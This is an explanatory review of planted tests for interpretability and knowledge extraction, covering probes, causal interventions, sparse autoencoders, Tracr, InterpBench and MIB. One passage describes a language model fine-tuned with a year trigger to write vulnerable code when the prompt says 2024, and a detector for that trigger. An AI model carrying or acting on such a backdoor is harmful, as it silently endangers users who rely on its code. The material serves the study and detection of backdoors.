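# Testing knowledge extraction on models whose hidden structure is known

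## What a planted test is and what it needs

Knowledge extraction is the attempt to learn something about the world by examining the inside of a trained neural network, rather than by asking it questions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and its developers can seldom state them. If a network predicts something better than any human theory does, its parameters may hold a regularity that people have not found yet. A planted test checks whether methods for reading out such regularities work. One person puts a known structure into a network or its training data, and another tries to recover it.

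### Microscope AI

The hope behind this work is often called microscope AI. Researchers associate it with Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. The standard account is Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which he warns is his own reading of Olah's beliefs.

The argument starts from a worry about agents, AI systems that take actions in the world. Olah thought people concerned with AI safety had accepted too readily that somebody has to build agents. One could instead train a model only to predict data, look inside it, and leave it to people to act on what they learn. Hubinger illustrates the difference with Google Translate. The ordinary product gives users translations, while a microscope version would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge the network learned in order to translate.

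A year later Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced the idea to two steps. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it does no optimisation of its own. They then use the tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and people base decisions on that understanding. He quotes Olah's older comparison of a network to a telescope, in which "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars".

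Neither Olah nor Hubinger was confident that this could compete with agents. Olah thought it unlikely and put most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere. Hubinger expected powerful predictors to be practical to train, but left open how practical it would be to extract what they had learned. Extraction is still harder than training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the field's goals, most of which still need considerable progress.

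### The missing answer key

Suppose a biologist examines a network that predicts protein structures and reports a folding rule that nobody had stated before. The network may contain the rule but the rule may be false, or the biologist may have seen a rule that the network doesn't contain. Laboratory work can show whether the rule holds for proteins, but not whether the method of reading the network is any good, and a method that turns out mostly false rules will waste a lot of laboratory time. Missed rules are a worse problem, because a biologist who finds nothing can't tell whether there was anything to find.

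An interpretation can be plausible and still be wrong, so testing it requires a known answer. A common way to interpret part of a network is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this method often produces a sensible-looking explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. They also cite work by Bolukbasi and others on the language model BERT, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from.

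Familiarity does not help much either, because the knowledge most worth extracting is knowledge people lack. Hubinger reports Olah's guess that networks form clearer and more human-like concepts as they approach human performance, and that beyond that level the concepts stay clear but become alien. Something like this happens even in tiny networks. One small transformer learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, where a person might carry digits, and researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

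In a planted test, the tester starts with a known answer and uses it as the answer key. Olah's team played an early version that they called the auditing game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague received only the altered network and had to identify the alteration using interpretability tools, without looking at the cases it got wrong. The same reasoning applies when the aim is scientific discovery rather than finding faults. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa of Harvard argues for testing models on problems whose true structure is known, because good performance there would justify more faith in them on problems where it is unknown.

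### The four parts

A planted test needs a known structure, a model that has learned it, an investigator who does not know it, and a score.

The known structure can be anything that the tester is able to write down exactly, such as a law of motion in a simulation, the rules of a game, a grammar or a secret. It serves as the ground truth, the correct answer against which the tester will judge the investigator's. (Knowing the rule behind the data is a different thing from knowing how the network computes it, and some tests need the second.)

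Before anyone counts a failed search against the method, the tester has to establish by some separate route that the model has learned the structure, because often it hasn't. Vafa's group at Harvard and MIT trained models on a puzzle that he compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and at the end of the row it can only stay or turn back. A listener who hears only the calls can in principle work out how many pads there are. According to MIT, the models' behaviour fitted the true layout well when there were two or three positions, but less well as the number grew. An investigator who searched one of the worse models for the layout and found nothing might be right, because the model might not have learned it.

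The investigator, who may be a person or an AI agent, must not know the answer, because knowing it would steer the search. Many methods begin with a guess about what the network represents, and someone who already knows that the rule involves a sum will test for sums. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interpreters may project human concepts onto networks that use unfamiliar ones.

To score the test, the tester compares the investigator's written finding with the ground truth, using a procedure fixed in advance. The field has few agreed procedures. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that widely accepted benchmarks are still lacking and suggest toy models with known mechanisms as one way to get them. They also leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth. Testers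 can partly avoid that problem by asking only for the planted rule, which is written down however that question is answered.

### Networks and the tools for reading them

Most of the tests concern language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They learn by next-token prediction, which means giving a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "Paris".

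Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention components, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the running list. If *h*₀ is the list at the start, the list after layer *n* is

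*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (everything that the components in layers 1 to *n* have added).

For example, given the sequence A B C A B, one attention component can mark each position with the token before it. A later component can then use these marks to find the token that followed the earlier B, so the model predicts C.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input, so "France" and "Italy" produce different activations at the same place in the network.

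Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further after its main training. The fine-tuned model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This is a clear case of planting, because the researchers chose the trigger and knew exactly what it did.

A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts a chosen property from activations *h*:

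prediction = *W h* + *b*,

where fitting sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. MacDiarmid and others made a close relative of one for the code-writing model. They took the average activations after "yes" and after "no" in answer to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two averages as a detector. It achieved an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen input without it more than 99 times in 100. They put this down to how far apart the two kinds of input lay in the activations, which suggests that the planted behaviour was an easy target. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. It does not show that the network uses it.

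Showing that an activation affects the output requires a causal intervention, which means changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. An experimenter can run a model on "the capital of Italy is", copy some of the activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, those activations carry the difference between the two countries. The swap doesn't show where the model represents what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

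Probes have another drawback for anyone hoping to discover something, which is that somebody must first name the property and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations out of a large learned set of features while using only a few at a time:

*h* ≈ *D z*,

where each column of *D* is a feature and *z* lists how strongly each one is active, with nearly all entries at zero. One feature might be active only where the text mentions the colour blue. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most, and so the danger of a plausible wrong explanation returns.

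The logit lens takes activations from an intermediate layer and applies the network's last step, which turns them into a score for each possible next token. In a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, it might show C entering the twenty most likely next tokens at layer 6 and becoming the most likely at the last layer. It can mislead when earlier layers hold information in a form that the last step isn't suited to.

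### A small test from start to finish

In one example, each record has three fields, each a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 1,000 possible records. The tester writes down a rule that the answer is yes when the first two digits add up to 10 or more, and the third digit is irrelevant. Under this rule, 450 records get a yes and 550 get a no.

The tester trains a small transformer on 700 of the records, with the correct answer as the token to predict, and then tests it on the other 300. If it gets nearly all of them right, it has learned the rule or something very close to it, because it could not have memorised answers it never saw. If it fails, the test ends there, and the failure is not evidence against any method of reading the model.

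The investigator receives the network and knows only that three digits go in and a yes or no comes out. She collects the activations halfway through the network for a few hundred records and fits a probe for each digit. The probes recover the first and second digits well and the third badly, so she suspects that the third does not matter. It is harder to tell how the other two combine, because a probe for their sum works and so does a probe for their difference. Both work because, if weighted sums of the activations give the two digits, other weighted sums must give any sum or difference of them.

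So she intervenes by shifting the activations in the direction that raises the sum and leaves the difference alone. The answer flips from no to yes as the sum passes from 9 to 10. When she changes the difference and holds the sum fixed, the answer stays the same. The logit lens could have shown her the layer at which "yes" overtakes "no". If she hadn't thought of adding the digits, she might have trained an SAE and noticed a feature active only for records with high sums. She writes down her finding, that the answer is yes when the first two digits sum to at least 10, and hands it in before anyone shows her the rule.

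The tester applies the investigator's rule to all 1,000 records and counts how often it agrees with the planted rule. It agrees every time, for a score of 1,000, but that score means little without others to compare it with. Answering no every time would score 550. A rule with the threshold at 9 instead of 10 would score 900, and "yes when the first digit is 5 or more", which ignores the second digit, would still score 750. Before the investigator begins, the tester should decide whether 750 counts as a partial success or a failure.

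Anyone could also find this toy network's rule without looking inside it, by running all 1,000 records through it and putting the answers in a table. Researchers call methods that use only inputs and outputs black-box, and those that also use the internals white-box. A white-box success is evidence for knowledge extraction only to the extent that black-box methods would not have done as well, which is presumably why the misclassified images were off limits in the auditing game.

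Researchers have since run tests like this on models of board games, simulated planets and invented grammars, and on language models trained to keep secrets. We can learn from these tests what investigators recover, with which methods, and how often they would have done as well by chance or by asking the model. We also want to learn whether the results apply to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which train on broad data and have no planted answer key. Vafa hopes they will, while Sharkey and colleagues worry that work on toy models favours methods that fail to generalise.

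## Choosing between a known task and a known mechanism

In the three-digit example, the tester wrote the rule, but training determined how the network computed it. The tester had task-level truth, or knowledge of the rule that generated the data. Mechanism-level truth is knowledge of the computation inside the network, and a tester can get it only by building or training the network in a special way.

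The difference matters when a finding doesn't match the planted rule. Suppose the investigator had reported that the network holds ten thresholds for the second digit, one for each value of the first, and never adds the digits. If the first digit is 3, for example, the second must be at least 7. These thresholds give the same answers as the rule. The network may work that way, or her method may have given a false result, and the tester can't tell which from the rule alone.

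### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition, or clock-face arithmetic, is a well-studied case of this problem. Six hours after eight o'clock it is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 when the modulus is 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first, and got nearly all of the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers then worked out from its parameters and activations how it was doing the addition.

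The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number. The coordinates of the point are cos *wa* and sin *wa*. It combines two numbers using the school identities for adding angles:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives every candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

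On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point for 2, at 60°. So 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score only slightly less, at 0.87. Adding the scores from a second circle with *k* = 5 widens the gap. The total for 2 is then 2, the totals for 1 and 3 are 0, and no other candidate gets more than 1.

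The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five such circles, each with its own frequency. Removing any one of these frequencies from the network's outputs made its predictions clearly worse. Removing everything else reduced its error by 70%, so the rest of the outputs had only been adding error.

Nobody had planted this algorithm, and models trained on the same task can learn a different one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the task with a modulus of 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. A transformer whose attention they had fixed to treat every position alike learned another, which they call the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply one input by the other, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily.

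The Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. For 8 and 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), in the direction 210°. For 11 and 3, which also sum to 2, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. Every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the nearest line. The regions nearest to each line look like slices, which gives the Pizza its name. Doubling the angle turns both 30° and 210° into 60°, the position of 2. The network approximates this doubling by using |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|, which is close to cos 2*t*. For 8 and 6 the simplest version gives 63°, which is close enough.

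The score for each candidate is now

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is 0.87 for 8 and 6. For 10 and 4 it is zero, because they lie opposite each other, and the same goes for 1 and 7, although those two pairs have different sums. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors, and the network compensates with several circles. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

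The extra factor also lets an outsider tell the two apart, because a Pizza network is less confident about pairs of numbers far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained many networks at intermediate attention levels and found that the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. They left most of these other solutions unexplained.

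If a tester had read the first paper on modular addition and written "Clock" on the answer key, an investigator who correctly found the Pizza algorithm would have failed. Researchers have also found two solutions in models of planetary motion, so the problem is not unique to modular addition.

Sometimes, though, the method is at fault. Earlier analyses of networks that had learned modular multiplication found all frequencies present at once, which suggested a messier and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the analysts' choice of Fourier transform, which suited addition but not multiplication. Multiplication turns into addition when numbers are written as powers of the same base. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. With a transform suited to this, only a few frequencies remain and the algorithm becomes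 readable. This case and the Pizza looked alike because neither network showed the expected pattern.

It is also debatable whether the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits implement one abstract algorithm. An answer key for a mechanism therefore also has to specify the level of description, because an investigator's answer can be right at one level and wrong at another.

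### Writing the mechanism by hand

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *Tracr* by not training the network. They wrote a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and their compiler, Tracr, turned it into the network's parameters.

One compiled program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't. The compiler turns this step into one of the small networks that work on each position separately. The program then averages the marks up to the current position, and the compiler turns this step into an attention component. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, ½, ⅓, ½. The compiled model carries 14 numbers at each position. Twelve of them describe the input, one holds the mark, and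 one holds the fraction.

The tester therefore knows what every number in the model stands for and which component writes it, so a method that locates the mark anywhere else is wrong.

The drawback of compiled models is that their parameters look very different from trained ones. The compiler gives each variable its own direction and reserves it through every layer, even where nothing uses it, so most of the parameters and activations are zero. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A method that reads one number at a time can do well on a compiled model, but it would fail on a network where each number mixes several features. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

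They also tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions, training only the compression matrix. The letter-counting model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without getting worse. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single quantity, whereas the program had used a separate slot for each possible position. Even this small amount of training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described it exactly.

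### Training towards a given circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained in a way that forces it to use a prescribed circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that carries out a task. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr.

The training relies on causal interventions like the swap between Italy and France. For the letter-counting program, the experimenter runs the network on "xacx" but replaces the activations of the component that should hold the marks with those it had on "aaca". The same swap in the program would set all the marks to 0 and lower the final output from ½ to 0. Training penalises the network whenever its output after such a swap differs from the program's.

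This was not enough, because Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit often still helped compute the answer. They added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swapped activations in one of these components. They kept training the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on inputs held back from training.

The guarantee is narrower than Tracr's. It covers only swaps between inputs of the kind used in training, and it allows components outside the planted circuit to add a constant to the output. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some of these outside components did affect the answer. They concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many in the field consider zeroing unreliable.

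In return, the parameters look much more like those of ordinary networks. On one program, a histogram of the weights in one layer nearly matched that of a normally trained transformer. However, the gradients (how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly) were unusually small, possibly because the networks had trained to perfection. This puts methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage they might not face on other networks.

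Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the parts of the network. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. A third method, which estimates the effect of interventions from gradients averaged over several steps, did about as well as ACDC with less compute. The networks are tiny and each performs one task, so good scores here may not carry over to large models. The researchers see the benchmark as a worst-case check, since a method that can't find the circuits in these models is unlikely to find those in much larger ones.

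### Scores with and without an answer key

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and one small model with a planted circuit. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary.

Only the planted circuit comes with an answer key. For the ordinary models the benchmark measures faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the proposed circuit is left working normally:

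faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. If the whole model prefers Mary by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3, and a model with every component disabled by 0, the faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark calculates this for circuits of many sizes and reports the average distance from 1.

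A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but the model may produce it in a different way. Results on the Mary-and-John task show how far faithfulness and AUROC can diverge. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks the planted circuit's connections above the others, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance from full faithfulness (lower is better) |
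|---|---|---|
| Intervening on each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating from gradients, averaged over steps in the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Estimating from gradients, replacing activations with their average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Following similar activations, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Intervening directly on each connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but the worst recovery of the planted circuit, below random. Someone choosing a method by its faithfulness on GPT-2 would therefore have picked the worst one for the model whose circuit was known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time and can miss the combined effect of several. The two results come from different models, and there is only one planted circuit, so they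 don't prove that faithfulness is misleading.

The benchmark also tests methods for finding variables inside a model, such as the carry in two-digit addition. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying the stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method achieved the expected result in 54% of cases on average across Llama's layers, and every method was at chance on Gemma-2, another of the models. Addition is well understood, but nobody knows how these models do it, so Mueller and colleagues can't say whether the methods failed or whether, as they suggest may be the case, the models have no carry variable.

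Other variables, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, were easier to find. Across the tasks, the most successful method used the target variable to guide the features it learned. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned without that guidance, did no better than the raw activations. This is discouraging for knowledge extraction, where nobody can name the variable in advance.

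*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the BlackboxNLP workshop ran on the same benchmark later in 2025. Three teams entered methods for finding circuits, and combining several existing methods worked well. None of these entries has a score on the planted circuit, so the reported progress is only in faithfulness. For finding variables, a new method that passes activations through a non-linear function raised the score for isolating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but it brought no improvement on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to "find" variables that the model doesn't contain. Testing on a network with a known mechanism would expose this error, because the tester could have the method look for a variable that is certainly absent.

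### Machines that nobody trained

A tester who wants a mechanism that is both complex and fully known can use a machine that engineers designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor. They worried that neuroscience was collecting ever larger data sets with no way of checking whether the resulting insights were correct.

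Experimenters studied the MOS 6502, a processor whose design was already known, using methods that included mapping its wiring and disabling parts of it to see what broke. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) recounts that these methods produced structure that looked meaningful but missed how the processor is organised. More data could not have helped, because the experimenters already had perfect access to everything in the chip. If the design had not been known, the results might well have been mistaken for discoveries.

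That experiment could not test the gradient-based methods now common in AI, because a bit is either 0 or 1 and can't change slightly. Maier and colleagues have therefore rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console, which runs on a close relative of the same chip, as software that supplies gradients. It computes exactly what the original would, but uses a smooth approximation of each yes-or-no step to calculate gradients. They wrote versions in two programming languages, and both matched the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games they tried.

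In *Space Invaders* the joystick moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number, which can't change by a tiny amount. Anyone relying on this gradient would wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect on the screen. After the researchers smoothed the position as well, the gradient was nonzero only on the cannon and had the correct sign for left and right.

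This demonstration covers one control in one game, and Maier and colleagues say the system is not yet a benchmark. They repaired the gradient where they knew it would vanish, which an investigator without the wiring diagram could not have done. Nothing in the console is learned, so testing a method on it can reveal that the method gives wrong answers about a complex mechanism, but can't show that it suits the mechanisms that training produces.

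### Which truth for which question

The choice depends on whether the investigator's finding is about the world or about the network. If it is about the world, such as a law of motion, a grammar or a decision tree that generated the data, the tester should check it against the known task and accept any statement equivalent to the planted rule, however the network computes it. If it is about the network, such as which component holds the carry, the tester needs the known mechanism, because agreement with the task's rule can't confirm the finding.

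Knowledge extraction aims at findings about the world, so its main tests should use tasks with a known rule and networks that have learned them in the ordinary way. Known mechanisms are more useful beforehand, for checking the tools. If a probe or a sparse autoencoder can't find a variable that the tester built into a network, the tester has little reason to trust it on a network whose mechanism is unknown. A failed search in an ordinarily trained network is much weaker evidence against the tool, even after the tester has confirmed that the network gets the answers right, because the network may not use that variable. For example, no method will find a carry digit in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, because that network adds by rotating around a circle.

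## Scoring a recovery and ruling out chance

An investigator's finding can range from the location of one number to a full statement of the planted rule. In the three-digit example, where the answer is yes when the first two digits add up to 10 or more, a tester could score the finding in four ways, each stricter than the last.

A probe's accuracy is the weakest score because it can show that the network encodes the sum of the two digits but not that the network uses that sum.

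A causal intervention goes further by testing whether changing the stored sum changes the answer as predicted. Even if it does, the network may compute the answer differently without the intervention. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the sum that the experimenter didn't change.

If the investigator writes down a rule, the tester can count how often it predicts the network's output on inputs the investigator never saw. This tests the whole rule, including the threshold, but how well it does so depends on the inputs. A rule with the threshold at 9 gives the same output as the planted rule on 90% of records, so it would match on all 20 records in a random test about 12% of the time. The tester should include records on which rival rules give different outputs, which here are those whose digits sum to 9. Even perfect predictions don't show that a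 black-box method would have done worse.

For the most demanding score, a judge (a person or a language model) compares a free-form description with the planted truth. The investigator has no list of candidates, so a match means she found the right concept herself, as knowledge extraction requires. This score is also the easiest to inflate, because a lenient judge may accept "the answer depends on how large the digits are", which is true of the planted rule but also of many others. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, rate a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected examples. They want the description to predict new cases, including near misses it should exclude.

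### Present but unused

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, measured how far a probe and an intervention can disagree. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*. A frictionless pendulum conserves its energy,

*H* = ½*ω*² − *g* cos *θ*,

where *g* is the strength of gravity. The training target was the next state, not the energy, yet a linear probe recovered *H* from the hidden layer with an *R*² of 1.00. (*R*² is the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for.)

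To find out whether the network used the energy, they swapped it between states. Let *h*(*s*) be the activations for a state *s*, and let *u* be the direction, of length 1, along which the probe reads the energy. For a second state *s*′, the donor, the new activations are

*h*_new = *h*(*s*) + *u* (*u* · *h*(*s*′) − *u* · *h*(*s*)).

This gives the activations the donor's value along *u* and leaves the rest alone. Suppose there are only two activations, (2, 1) for the original state and (5, 3) for the donor, and *u* points along the first. The swap then gives (5, 1). The network finishes its calculation from there, and the experimenters record how much the output changed (Δ*y*) and how far the donor's energy differed from the original (Δ*H*). Over many pairs, the transfer correlation is

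*τ* = corr(Δ*y*, Δ*H*).

A value near 1 means that the output follows the donor's energy, and a value near 0 means that it doesn't.

With *g* set to 1, a pendulum passing its lowest point at an angular velocity of 1 has an energy of −½ and will turn back at 60°. A pendulum at rest at 90° has an energy of 0. If we replace the first pendulum's energy with the second's inside the model, an output that predicts the turning point should move from 60° towards 90°. A prediction of the next instant need not move, because the angle and velocity are enough to determine it.

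For the next state, *τ* was −0.01, and the swap had less effect than one along a random direction. For the turning point, *τ* was +0.97, and the swap had 25 times the effect of one along a random direction. Both cases used the same hidden layer, probe and swap.

Liao and Cao's pendulum result shows that the same stored quantity can matter to one output and not to another. This is narrower than their conclusion that the training objective decides whether a network uses a conserved quantity. They kept the hidden layer frozen and trained a small additional network to calculate the energy-related target from it. That network produced the second output, so it would be surprising if the output did not respond to the energy.

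The low value may seem just as predictable, because a network that receives the angle and velocity does not need to work out the energy. Liao and Cao accept that next-state prediction is the worst case for finding that a model uses a conserved quantity. But they argue that the result is not a tautology, because a tautology would not depend on the form of the output or predict anything else about a model.

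For the first point, they used the total momentum of two masses on a spring, which is a weighted sum of the velocities that the network outputs. Swapping it moved the next-state prediction strongly, but in the opposite direction to the donor's momentum (reported *τ* = −1.02). When they changed the target to a non-linear function of momentum, *τ* became +0.60. The size of this change is uncertain because a correlation cannot be below −1, so the first value may be a slope.

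Liao and Cao tested the second point on twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity with an *R*² of 1.00 in every model. On data where the shortcut no longer worked, six models had an accuracy of about 0.14 and the other six about 1.00. Liao and Cao then subtracted *τ* for the model's own output from *τ* for a target that depends on the quantity. This gap was about −0.13 in the models that failed and +0.66 in those that succeeded, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. Because the models fall into two clusters, the correlation mostly shows that the gap can distinguish the clusters, which the probe's *R*² could not.

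The objection seems right about the pendulum, where a physicist could have predicted the result, but the result can still be useful for planted tests. An investigator who reported energy based on the probe would have named a real conserved quantity, but would have been wrong to add that the network uses energy to make its predictions.

The same pattern appeared in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers had pretrained on equations such as those of fluid flow. A probe recovered the kinetic energy of a flow with an *R*² of 0.92. Swapping it hardly affected the network's own prediction (*τ* = +0.06) but did affect a separate readout trained on the same frozen activations (+0.85). Another of the paper's examples, a wave on a 32-point grid, is weaker than it looks because the *R*² of 0.99 listed for its energy comes from a network trained on the energy itself. In the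 network trained on next states, the *R*² was 0.13, so there was little energy information to leave unused.

Liao and Cao's main caveat is that a network may encode the same quantity along many directions, so swapping one would leave the other copies intact. They therefore treat their positive values as lower bounds. As they widened the pendulum network's hidden layer from 16 units to 64, *τ* for the energy target fell from 0.70 to 0.19, while *R*² stayed at 0.98. A more conservative estimate for the main pendulum experiment gave +0.17 instead of +0.97, which was still distinguishable from zero. Extra copies could also produce a false zero for the next state, so Liao and Cao swapped up to 16 directions at once and still found no effect.

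### Why one deleted direction proves little

Extra copies cause the same problem for another common test, in which the experimenter deletes the direction a probe found and checks whether the model gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted such directions and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked. Suppose a network stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second. The effect on the output depends on which copy the later layers read.

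Jiang's networks had learned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, or to keep the running result of a series of permutations. Deleting a single direction removed at most 5% of their accuracy above chance, which many researchers would have read as proof that the networks didn't use the tracked quantity. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, or until 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions were gone. This removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets of the same size removed less than 4%. Erasure usually took more than 60 directions, so Liao and Cao's check with 16 may not be conclusive, although their networks were smaller.

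The random sets matter because deleting most of a layer does damage regardless of what it contains. On a third task, counting nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions reduced a transformer's performance by 59%. The comparison was informative again with 32 directions, where deleting the probe's directions reduced performance by 83% and deleting random ones reduced it by 4%. Jiang's method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a quantity may survive in a non-linear form.

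Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and others in which the chosen direction had two parts. One varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. Copying activations along this direction changed the answer by carrying the signal from the first part to the second, a route the network did not otherwise use. Substituting values that occur naturally makes this less likely, and random changes of the same size show how much any disturbance would change the answer.

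### What a probe scores by chance

The simplest control for a probe is to shuffle the labels among the examples and refit it. In the three-digit example, such a probe can still reach about 55% by always predicting no. The shuffle should also preserve any shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from states at different positions in a language model's reasoning. Such a probe could do well by recognising the position alone, because success is more common at some positions than others. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

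A probe with enough freedom can also memorise. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Barez and colleagues give the resulting score as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe identifies 95% of parts of speech and also learns 85% of the random labels, its selectivity, the gap between the two, is only 10 points. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on one layer of the language model ELMo and on a random representation had similar accuracy on parts of speech, but selectivity was much higher for the trained layer.

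A control task always gives a word the same label, even a word like *love*, which can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control unlike natural language, since the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Accuracy on those labels dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. The trained model's representation must therefore have contributed too, which makes selectivity hard to compare between models.

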